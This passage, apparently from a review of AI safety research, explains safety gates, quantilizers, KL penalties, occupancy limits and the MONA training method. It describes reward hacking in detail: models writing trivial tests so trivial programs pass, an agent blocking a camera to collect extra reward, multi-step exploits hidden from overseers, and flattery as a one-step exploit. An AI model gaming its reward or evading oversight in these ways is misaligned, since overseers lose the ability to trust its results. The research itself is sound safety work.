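The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the test makes exactly the same error on every proposal, retrying adds nothing and the chance stays at 0.05. In the worst case, the errors never overlap, and the chance reaches 0.50 after 10 tries and 1 after 20. Real tests probably fall somewhere in between, since similar proposals tend to cause similar errors. A generator that produces very different proposals is more dangerous, but also more likely to find something new.

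Wan and colleagues fix this by certifying a whole set of actions at once. Before considering any proposal, the gate calculates the set of actions it will admit, and its error rate is the probability that this set contains *any* bad action. Retrying no longer helps, because the set does not change between tries. A generator can get a bad action through only if the set contains one, in which case an unlucky or hostile generator may pick it. The probability of a bad set is therefore exactly the risk from the worst possible generator, and Wan and colleagues prove that no weaker condition gives the same protection.

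An error rate of 5 percent would still be far too high for an aircraft. The bound adds up the risk from every decision, so after 20 decisions it reaches 100 percent and guarantees nothing. A gate that decides ten times a second would reach that point in two seconds.

Wan and colleagues suggest a better way to count the risk. The gate tracks a range of possible system states, built so that, with high probability, the true state stays inside the range for the whole mission. It then allows only actions that are acceptable in every state in the range. If this check is an exact calculation, the statistical risk counts once for the mission instead of once per decision. More accurate sensors narrow the range and so allow more actions.

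The guarantee assumes that no action bypasses the gate. If the generator can sometimes command the controls directly, the gate's error rate no longer limits the harm. Skipping the check when the generator reports high confidence is also a bypass, since a bad generator could always report high confidence. The backup must work, apart from a small failure probability that engineers establish at the design stage and add to the total. The estimate of the system's state must remain valid whatever the generator does. The proof covers only a single gate, so a system with separate gates on several channels would need a new analysis.

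Under these conditions, a company could replace the generator during a mission without weakening the guarantee. A worse generator would cause more refusals and more use of the backup, but would not raise the bound on the probability of harm.

### Situations that the gate cannot tell apart

Even a perfectly designed gate depends on what its sensors can detect. Wan and colleagues consider an action that is acceptable in one situation and unacceptable in another, and prove that

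*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

Here *α* is the largest allowed probability that the gate certifies a set containing an unacceptable action in the bad situation, and *β* is the probability that it refuses the good action in the good situation. The last term, *δ*, measures how much the distribution of sensor readings differs between the two situations. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

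A gate cannot be both safe and useful unless its readings distinguish the good situation from the bad one. In the bad situation, the gate may admit the action with probability at most *α*. The probability of any response to the readings differs by at most *δ* between the two situations, so the gate can admit the action in the good situation with probability at most *α* + *δ*.

Suppose the two situations differ detectably by only 0.1. Someone who saw the readings, and knew that both situations were equally likely, could guess the right one at most 55 percent of the time. If the gate's risk is 5 percent, it can admit the good action at most 15 percent of the time. It must therefore falsely reject that action at least 85 percent of the time, and no better decision rule would avoid this.

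For the cooling controller that set its chiller to 47°F, *δ* is 0 because its readings could not distinguish a faulty main sensor from an accurate one. A gate that admitted this setting at most 5 percent of the time when the sensor was faulty could therefore admit it no more often than that when the sensor was accurate. An independent thermometer would raise *δ* by helping to distinguish the two cases.

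Heron's head-on attacks are also harder to judge outside the simulator. A gate with perfect information could distinguish a pass at 100 feet from a collision, but real sensors might give nearly the same readings before either one, particularly if the opponent could turn either way at the last moment. A gate that allows only a low risk of collision would then have to refuse most of the passes that would have been harmless.

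The aircraft can operate safely despite the limit. Engineers may be able to show during design that the bad situation cannot arise, for instance because the two aircraft will always fly at different altitudes. The gate can allow a different action that is acceptable in both situations, such as a wider pass. If no such action exists, the backup can take over. An operator might also deliberately accept a higher risk, which would be easier to justify for an uncrewed aircraft over an empty range than for one with a pilot aboard.

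The gate can sometimes gather more information before it decides. In the standard statistical model that Wan and colleagues use as an example, their upper limit on *δ* grows with the square root of the number of measurements, so quadrupling the measurements at most doubles it. If the existing sensors cannot register the difference, *δ* stays at 0 no matter how many measurements the gate takes, and only a different kind of sensor would help.

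## Quantilizers and KL penalties: staying close to trusted behavior

A safety gate requires a list of harmful actions in advance. When nobody can write that list, designers can start from a *trusted policy*, a reference whose behavior they accept as safe enough, and limit how far the system departs from it. Trusted policies often imitate people, in the hope that people seldom do anything disastrous and that a system that acts much like them seldom will. The limit also restricts brilliant actions, because people seldom take those either.

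### How a quantilizer works

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, proposed a limit of this kind called the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with a program whose task is to win money on the stock market. If its objective counts only money, it may choose a plan that crashes the market. A quantilizer does not simply take the plan with the highest estimated value. Instead, it follows three steps:

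1. Rank the possible actions by estimated value.
2. Keep the best ones until they account for a fraction *q* of the trusted policy's probability.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to how often the trusted policy would choose them.

Suppose a trusted trader chooses among four trades 60, 30, 9 and 1 percent of the time, and the rarer a trade is, the higher its estimated value. With *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps the two rarest trades, which together make up 10 percent of the trader's choices. It picks the rarest trade with probability 0.1 and the second rarest with probability 0.9. A program that maximized estimated value would pick the rarest trade every time. With *q* = 1, the quantilizer imitates the trader.

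Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the trusted policy and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. The kept actions had a total probability of *q*, so making them add up to 1 multiplies each by 1/*q*. Every discarded action gets 0. No action can therefore exceed

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm an action causes, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

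Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected harm is thus at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted policy. Nobody has to know *c*, because the bound holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. The quantilizer has the highest estimated value of any policy that respects the cap, because it gives the top-ranked actions all the probability the cap allows.

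With *q* = 0.01, a disaster that the trusted policy would cause one time in a million happens at most one time in 10,000. Google put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at one in 10,000, and the quantilizer would choose a brilliant action that rare at most 1 percent of the time. Choosing it half the time would require a *q* of 0.0002 or less, and at 0.0002 the same disaster could happen as often as once in 200 decisions.

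The ranking helps if it puts the disaster near the bottom, because the quantilizer then discards it. The cap matters when the estimate is wrong and the disaster ranks near the top, because the quantilizer then cannot distinguish it from a discovery.

### Where the guarantee fails

MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when they make many decisions in a row. Suppose a trader randomly buys or sells one share each minute, with equal probability. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 that always ranks selling higher will sell every minute, which is twice the trader's rate and the most that *q* allows. But the trader has about a one-in-a-million chance of selling for 20 minutes in a row, while the quantilizer is certain to. If a long run of sales starts a panic, the cap on each decision gives almost no protection. Designers can restore the protection by treating the whole 20-minute sequence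 as one action, but then they have to rank and sample whole sequences.

The bound also does not cover benefits. A quantilizer with a small *q* discards most of what the trusted policy does, which may include routine behavior that prevents accidents. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into the stated reward and an unstated part, *I*. Suppose *I* is never positive and averages no worse than −*k* under the trusted policy. The quantilizer's average unstated loss is then at most *k*/*q*. If *I* can be as high as *c*, the guarantee worsens by (1 − *q*)*c*/*q*, which is 99*c* for *q* = 0.01. If *I* has no upper or lower limit, only exact imitation of the trusted policy has any guarantee.

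Carey also considers the reverse case, in which unstated harm has a limit but unstated benefit does not. Either plain imitation or plain maximization then has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. This fits AlphaGo, where a bad move could at worst lose a game, so free search made sense.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. A car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being farther to the right. A hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward. In a pinball game, the unwanted strategy was to keep the ball bouncing indefinitely between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaws in all three rewards, and the quantilizers performed the intended tasks better. However, a quantilizer clearly did better than plain imitation only on the hopping robot, with *q* = 0.01. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation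 on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee.

A shortage of data may be part of the reason. Carey's quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and the top 10 percent for pinball were only 38 recordings.

### The KL penalty in language models

Developers of language models often use a softer limit. In training from human feedback, they first fit a *reward model*, which predicts which responses people would prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model makes mistakes that the language model can learn to exploit. Developers therefore typically subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, often the same language model before this stage of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the quantity to maximize, on average over prompts and responses, as

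*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀).

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for response *y* to prompt *x*, *π* is the policy in training, *π*₀ is the reference policy, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The *KL divergence* measures how far apart the two policies are:

KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀) = Σ *π*(*y*) ln(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)).

The KL divergence is 0 if the policies are identical and infinite if *π* ever produces a response that *π*₀ never would. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*.

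A few nats permit a large change. To raise a one-in-10,000 action to an even chance while shrinking all other actions in proportion, a policy needs

0.5 ln(0.5/0.0001) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9999) ≈ 3.9 nats.

The same change for a one-in-a-million action takes about 6.2 nats. The divergence is an average over all the policy's actions, so a policy can use the whole allowance on a single rare action. A quantilizer's cap applies to each action separately. With *q* = 0.01, a quantilizer's divergence from its trusted policy is never more than ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The table compares the highest probability it can give a rare action with the highest allowed by a limit of 4.6 nats on the divergence alone.

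| Chance under the trusted policy | Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | KL limit of 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 57% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 38% |

The KL limit leaves far more room for an action like Move 37, but also for a disaster, because it barely distinguishes an action from one a hundred times rarer.

In training, *β* controls how heavily departures from the reference policy *π*₀ are penalized, but it sets no fixed limit on them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as a reference policy tilted toward high-reward responses. In the ideal case, the probability of each response is proportional to *π*₀(*y*)*e*^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*). A response with a one-in-10,000 chance under the reference policy then becomes as likely as not if its score is about 9.2*β* higher than that of the alternatives. A large enough error in the reward model can therefore outweigh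 the penalty.

The same formula never reduces a probability to zero. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that if the reference policy sometimes produces bad outputs, the best policy under the penalty does too, and a policy that produces fewer than that must score lower overall.

Experiments suggest that the penalty is often too weak to prevent reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training a language model to score well with a judge model, using penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight. This test used one base model and one training judge, and a heavier penalty might have worked, though perhaps by preventing the model from learning much. Still, the result agrees with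 Gao and colleagues (2023), who found no measurable gain from the penalty on their more reliable measure.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams among the developers who sometimes leave out the KL penalty.

### When the trusted policy is only a learned imitation

The calculations so far assume that the designers have the trusted policy itself, but they usually have a model that learned to imitate it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL penalty toward such an imitator can fail in unfamiliar situations, however safe the people it imitates are.

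Part of the problem is that KL divergences do not add up like distances. Suppose the trusted people would never take a certain action, but the imitator takes it with probability one in 1,000. The imitator is still an excellent model of the people, because the divergence from them to it is only 0.001 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, but the divergence from that policy to the people is infinite because it sometimes takes an action they never would.

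Such errors are reasonable for an imitator. In a situation unlike any in its data, it can't determine what the people it imitates would do, so it should assign some probability to many actions they would reject. Reinforcement learning can then find whichever of these actions earns the most reward and make it more likely.

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the people's past actions and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then switches to maximizing reward. Both fit the record so far equally well, so if the switch takes *n* extra bits to describe, the longer program keeps at least 2⁻ⁿ times the weight of the shorter one.

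A policy that waits for the event and then pursues reward therefore diverges from the imitator by only about *n* bits, or 0.69*n* nats. This divergence doesn't grow, however long the policy goes on pursuing reward. More data barely helps, because the simplest event that has yet to happen becomes more complex extremely slowly as the record grows. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

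No real system is an ideal imitator of this sort, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with a language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's lines. An automatic rating measured the sentiment of the student's replies, and the agent earned more reward the more positive they were. Mixtral also served as the imitator. A constant penalty was hard to tune because the agent either ignored it after finding a rewarding strategy or never learned much, so they instead built a strict limit into the agent of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

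The agents learned to say nothing. When the student also said nothing, the empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once both sides had been silent for a while, Mixtral itself predicted more silence. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. Another language model compared transcripts and judged plain Mixtral's teaching better than the 10-nat agents' about 85 percent of the time, and better than the 20-nat agents' about 89 percent.

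Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence rather than the average per token. Conversations ran to 256 tokens, so a total of 10 nats averages only 0.04 nats per token, which sounds strict. In longer conversations with the same total, empty replies were at least as frequent.

The experiment is less clear evidence about imitators. Even with a perfect imitator, 10 nats could make a one-in-22,000 behavior certain. The result supports the specific objection only if real teachers respond with repeated silence less often than that. Cohen and colleagues think this is likely, which seems reasonable, but they did not measure it. They also acknowledge that the experiment does not confirm their claim that reward-maximizing behavior tends to be simple.

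### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps every model of the trusted people that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of these models gives it. Suppose one plausible model gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 1 and 0. The pessimistic imitator then takes action A with probability 0.8, never takes action B, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.2.

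If the true model of the people is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overstates how likely they are to do something, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the people themselves. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

This would rule out many good surprises, since one plausible model that gives an action no probability is enough to exclude it. Cohen and colleagues accept that any limit of this kind could hold back a system that might otherwise far exceed human ability. When the system asks for help, a person could still approve an unfamiliar action. But that person has to judge the action, as an overseer does in MONA, and nobody managed to do that for Move 37.

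The theory predicts that requests for help become rare over time, but nobody could test this in 2024 because the exact method takes an impossible amount of computation and no good approximation existed. Using several separately trained models in place of all the plausible ones might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since the models might all miss the same possibility.

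### Limiting the states a system visits

A system can stay close to a trusted policy in each action and still produce very different outcomes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin controller for diabetes patients. Its reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin, so it learned to give slightly less than the trusted policy at each step, and over time the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

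Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limit how much the system changes its *occupancy measure*, the share of time it spends in each combination of state and action. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a sensible reward to choose if the goal is short commutes, because the two go together when people drive normally. But a system that maximized average speed learned to block the on-ramps with its cars, which kept the highway fast and left everyone behind them stuck. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so people had no evidence from normal driving about whether speed would still be a good measure when cars did.

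Let *r* be the correlation between the stand-in reward and the true reward in the situations the trusted policy visits. If the system visits no situation that the trusted policy never visits, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (stand-in gain − √((1 − *r*²)*χ*²))/*r*,

with both gains in standard deviations. The term *χ*², the *chi-squared divergence*, measures how different the two occupancy measures are. If *r* = 0.8, *χ*² = 1 and the stand-in reward rises by 0.8 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.25. A designer can calculate this without observing the true reward, but does need to know *r*.

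A limit on chi-squared divergence restricts rare events much more tightly than a limit on KL. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a chi-squared divergence of at most 99 from its trusted policy. A chi-squared limit of 99 alone, without requiring a quantilizer, would allow the probability of a one-in-10,000 event to rise to about 10 percent and that of a one-in-a-million event to about 1 percent. These probabilities fall between the two columns of the earlier table.

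Laidlaw and colleagues compared the methods in simulation. The table shows median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Higher (less negative) numbers are better.

| Task | Trusted policy | No limit | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
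| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every task, training without a limit did much worse than the trusted policy, and the occupancy penalty did better than the KL penalty on actions. The last column gives a rough idea of how much improvement the limit still prevented. The occupancy penalty achieved about 86 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward in glucose control, but only 11 percent for pandemic restrictions. Perhaps the best pandemic policies lead to situations that the trusted policy rarely reaches, in which case a limit of this kind will exclude them.

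For a chatbot that gives a single response, limits on actions and on occupancy are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between them to matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools. In their chatbot test, the chi-squared penalty did slightly better than the KL penalty, with a true reward of 16.94 against 16.81.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) retested this method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and found that the trained systems still visited some situations the trusted policy never did. The method uses a neural network to estimate how much more often the system visits a situation than the trusted policy would, and this network had not been trained enough. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced the unwanted visits. Liu and colleagues also point out that the original tests used the true reward to choose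 the penalty's strength, which designers could not do in practice.

Their own method trains the system against the worst reward function that still has correlation *r* with the stand-in. It achieved better worst-case results than the original and was competitive on the true reward. But the correlation does not constrain the true reward in situations the trusted policy never visits, so the worst case there is unlimited harm. If followed exactly, the method would make the system avoid every such situation, good or bad.

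The reported worst-case scores leave out runs that entered such situations, so they don't measure how the systems behave there. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the network detected no unvisited situations. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have failed to recognize them, since it has little or no data on situations that the trusted policy rarely or never reaches.

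## MONA: learning only plans that an overseer can foresee to be good

Quantilizers and KL penalties keep a system close to what trusted people already do. A less restrictive limit would let the system do things those people would never have thought of, as long as they could see in advance why each step was a good idea. In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a training method of this kind called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because the system gets no reward for a step's later consequences. The foresight comes from an *overseer*, a person or system that judges whether a proposed step is good.

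*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses *multi-step* exploits, which require at least two steps, none of them sufficient alone. Each step may look harmless. Developers usually deal with exploits by noticing them and correcting the reward, which fails if nobody notices. MONA is meant to remove the incentive to learn multi-step exploits, so that nobody has to recognize them. The idea predates the name, and *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* traces it mainly to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

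### The two objectives

In a situation *s*ₜ, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action *a*ₜ that maximizes

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + E[*γ* *r*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ₊₁) + *γ*² *r*(*s*ₜ₊₂, *a*ₜ₊₂) + …].

The first term is the immediate reward. The rest is the expected reward from all later steps, which the factor *γ* may discount. A step therefore gets credit for everything that follows from it, including results that nobody foresaw. MONA replaces all the later rewards with a single term and maximizes

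*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + *A*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

*A* is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer must make this forecast without observing the action's results.

Suppose a step earns no immediate reward but lets the agent tamper with the reward ten steps later. Ordinary training counts the later gain toward the step's score, so it reinforces the step. In MONA, the gain doesn't count toward the step's score unless the overseer foresees it and approves.

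Farquhar and colleagues prove this with a diagram of what influences what. A system has an incentive to control something only if a path runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. In ordinary training, such paths run through every later situation and reward, but in MONA they run only through the immediate situation, its reward and the overseer's approval. The system still has a reason to make its current step look good to the overseer, but no reason to prepare an exploit for later.

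The proof covers only incentives, so a system could still take the first step of an exploit by accident, or because of tendencies it had before this training. A later step could then earn an immediate reward by completing the exploit. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA offers no guarantee against this, but argue that a system is much less likely to stumble on an exploit than to find one through a search that rewards it.

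### Tests that were too easy

One experiment imitates developers depending on a system to help measure its own work. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a programming problem in plain English, wrote ten test cases for it, and then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but it wasn't told to judge how well they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the tests it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

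Gemini was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They trained it both in the ordinary way and with MONA, using the same scores. The only difference was whether the program's score also counted toward the earlier step of writing the tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was exploiting the setup. When asked to write a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The test was correct, and the model passed it with a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary model's programs just returned a constant.

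Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more of the measured reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. A developer who saw only the measured reward would have chosen the model that wrote worse programs.

The ordinary model's tests contained a warning sign before the exploit was clearly visible in the scores. One problem asked for a program to capitalize the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinary model tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences. Someone reading the tests could have noticed the difference, though narrow tests are also a common sign of carelessness.

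In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why MONA avoided the easy tests, since ten copies of a correct test are all correct. Lindner replied that the grader probably gave somewhat higher scores to more thorough tests, even though its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team had not tried a grader that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner expected that a model trained with one would keep its initial behavior, because nothing would push it toward or away from easy tests.

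So MONA removed the reward for easy tests, and the grader's mild preference for thorough ones may then have been enough to produce them. The result is still good evidence for MONA, because the model given ordinary training learned the exploit even with the same grader. It also suggests that an overseer needs only a rough sense of what good work looks like, provided that later rewards cannot outweigh the overseer's judgment.

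### Blocking a camera

The Camera Dropbox experiment involves longer plans. An agent moves around a simulated four-by-four grid with a hole in one corner and two boxes. The designers want it to push one box into the hole. A camera points at the hole, and the run ends when the camera registers a box going in. The reward is 1 for each box in the hole, minus 0.01 for every move. The agent can earn more by first blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

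To produce the overseer's forecasts, Farquhar and colleagues first trained a well-behaved policy that pushed in only one box. They set the approval for each move to this policy's expected reward from the resulting position onward.

Suppose the intended solution takes 6 moves and the exploit takes 20. The intended solution earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and the exploit earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80, so ordinary training reinforces the exploit. Suppose also that the well-behaved policy needs 5 more moves after a move toward the hole, and 9 more after a move that blocks the camera. The approvals are then 0.95 and at most 0.91. Both moves carry the same 0.01 penalty, so MONA favors the move toward the hole. The forecast for blocking the camera includes no reward for the second box because the well-behaved policy would not push it in.

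Farquhar and colleagues also varied the *optimization horizon*, the number of moves whose rewards count toward a decision. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and a horizon of 50 covers the whole run. With good forecasts, the agent never used the exploit at a horizon of 1. As the horizon grew, the agent first used the exploit from starting positions where it took the fewest moves, and eventually used it every time. When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons remained safe. Designers won't know how many steps an undiscovered exploit takes, so they would have to guess conservatively.

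In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent still unlearned this exploit under MONA, so MONA's benefit doesn't come only from keeping agents from discovering exploits.

Adding random errors to the forecasts made the agent less competent at short horizons. In the example, the approvals differ by only 0.04, so even modest errors can reverse their order. A longer horizon compensates because the agent relies more on actual rewards, but it also brings the agent closer to learning the exploit. Lindner told Filan that the safe range was still fairly wide, with horizons of roughly 5 to 15 moves giving good behavior, and that the errors did much less damage than expected.

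Random errors are probably the easy case, as Lindner acknowledged, because they rarely favor every step of an exploit. An overseer who consistently favored steps that prepare an exploit would be more dangerous, but these experiments did not test one. A bad overseer may also be worse than none, since the agent exploited the camera less without any forecasts than with very noisy ones, although it needed a longer horizon to complete the task without them.

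A longer horizon doesn't always earn more reward, either. Suppose an agent chooses between two paths, one with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and the other with −1, 10 and −100. If it looks one step ahead, it compares 1 with −1, takes the first path and earns 91 in total. If it looks two steps ahead, it compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and earns −91. Because of cases like this, Farquhar and colleagues could not prove a general rule about how the choice of horizon trades safety against performance.

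### Why exploits return with simulated outcomes

Checking the overseer's forecasts against what would actually happen can bring back the behavior that MONA prevents. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this in an experiment on loan decisions. Ordinary training had led a language model to rely on applicants' nationality, which the designers did not want, while training with MONA had not. They then had a frozen copy of the model finish the task after the first step, and used the quality of its decision as the approval for that step. With this change, the trained model relied on nationality again.

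The first step was now rewarded for its effect on the frozen model's decision. Training could reinforce anything that made the rewarded decision more likely, even if no overseer would have understood why it worked. The system could learn to influence the frozen model, so it no longer had to coordinate with its own later steps.

An overseer's approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. At the cautious end, overseers ask whether a step would help if they had to finish the task themselves. They can also ask whether it would help the system finish, which allows plans they could not carry out. The main language-model experiments used this approach, and Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be right in many cases. An overseer who wants better forecasts could hire a research team or open a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. At the far end, the overseer runs the task to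 its conclusion and rewards whatever scores well, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

A prediction market can fail even if its forecasts are accurate. Traders might notice that a step will lead to a high score through an exploit, and bet on the high score without telling anyone why. The overseer would then approve the step.

Filan generalizes the problem to any case where an overseer foresees that a step will lead to a high reward but doesn't foresee the bad method behind it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward has no reason to favor the step, and one who foresees both the reward and the method will refuse. For example, a system might propose setting up a company, and the overseer might correctly predict that it will be profitable but not that the profits will come from something shady.

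Lindner agreed that this could happen with a prediction market, but thought it unlikely when people imagine for themselves how a plan will unfold. That may be optimistic, since managers often trust the expected result and approve a plan without following every step. An overseer would have to judge the method as well, which takes more work and probably excludes more plans.

### A learned overseer in place of an ideal one

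The forecasts in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already did the task properly. No such policy exists for a new task, so a practical version of MONA would probably need an overseer that learns from examples. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) tried this with two simple statistical models. One estimated the probability of the intended behavior, the other estimated the probability of the exploit, and the approval was the difference between the two.

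The table compares Heath's best learned overseer with the results that the DeepMind team had released.

| | Ordinary training | MONA, ideal approval | MONA, best learned overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited the camera | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Did the intended task | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 1,536 |

The zero exploit rate with the learned overseer is much weaker evidence of safety than the zero rate with ideal approval. In about 88 percent of cases the agent did neither the intended task nor the exploit, and an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has little chance to exploit the task. Heath acknowledges this and suggests that the agent had too little training. More training might have made it competent or brought the exploit back.

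The study was small in other ways too, with the same four-by-four grid and only one run for most configurations. The figures in the first two columns come from the DeepMind team's files, so they confirm the team's reported results but do not independently replicate the experiment.

Heath's overseer also relied on examples that somebody had already identified as exploits, which MONA is supposed to do without. One of the overseer's two models needed them to learn to predict the exploit. A harder test would leave these examples out and check whether an overseer trained only on examples of good work could still guide the agent.

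### The price in lost discoveries

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA prevents a system from learning excellent strategies that people can't understand, as well as harmful ones. They write that Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible," to achieve with MONA. They describe a trade-off between a system's capacity for novel excellence and the strength of the evidence that its actions will do good.

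MONA's creators did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm. They advised developers to try monitoring for exploits and correcting them first. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures is unacceptable and developers don't trust their monitor to catch every one. They expected MONA to matter more for later systems, whose strategies people might not be able to evaluate.

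MONA lets a system take actions that its overseer would not. Suppose the approval for an action is the reward the overseer could expect by taking over afterward. A system trained with MONA then picks the available action with the highest approval. Because the overseer's own choice is always one of the options, Farquhar and colleagues can prove that, with accurate forecasts and perfect training, the system does at least as well as the overseer on the specified reward from every situation. Under these conditions, MONA can improve on imitating the overseer.

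How far a system trained with MONA can surpass its overseers depends on how much easier it is to recognize a good idea than to come up with one. Lindner told Filan about often recognizing a student's research proposal as excellent without being able to come up with it. If that is typical, a system trained on expert approval could become much better at research than the experts. But MONA favors the option with the *highest* approval, so the overseer has to prefer a strange idea to the familiar alternatives, not just find it plausible.

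Giving up strategies that the overseer can't understand is worthwhile if the expected harm from the bad ones outweighs the expected benefit from the good ones. That is not the case in Go, so MONA would be a poor choice there. MONA makes more sense for a system that manages a company's money. Such a system has a much vaguer goal than a Go program, and could raise its measured performance by influencing the people or tools that measure it. A high score from a plan that nobody understands is then weak evidence that the plan is good, and the harm could be severe.

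The experiments provide little evidence about how much is lost when MONA passes up good plans that the overseer can't recognize. Each had a known exploit and an ordinary good solution that the overseer could recognize, but no brilliant solution that the overseer would miss. This is why MONA gave up almost nothing when it produced better programs.

Filan proposed a better test, training a Go program with MONA using a good amateur's judgment as the approval, and measuring how far the program surpasses the amateur. Filan pointed out that some openings discovered by programs show their value only after about ten moves. A ten-move horizon might therefore recover them. Outside Go, ten steps might also be enough for an exploit.

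The case for waiting has become weaker since early 2025. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that more capable models now exploit their rewards in more sophisticated ways, up to coordinated autonomous cyberattacks, though the evidence is mixed on whether they do so more often. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the remedies for systems that act over many steps, because rewarding only the final result leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained. Worse exploits make a remedy more urgent, but they don't show that MONA works at scale. Lindner told Filan in 2025 that the team had hoped for a very realistic demonstration and had not achieved one.

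### Exploits that take one step

MONA does not prevent exploits that fit into a single step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test input and returned the expected answer, without solving the problem. The penalty for long code discouraged this. A chatbot that flatters its users is also using a single-step exploit, because each flattering reply earns approval immediately.

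Farquhar and colleagues argue that one-step exploits are easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones. A single step gives a system fewer ways to deceive its overseer and less opportunity to reach a situation that people don't understand. Designers choose how large a step is, and Lindner advises using the largest step in which the system could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up something irreversible. For example, an overseer might review a research assistant's approach after an hour instead of its results after a day.

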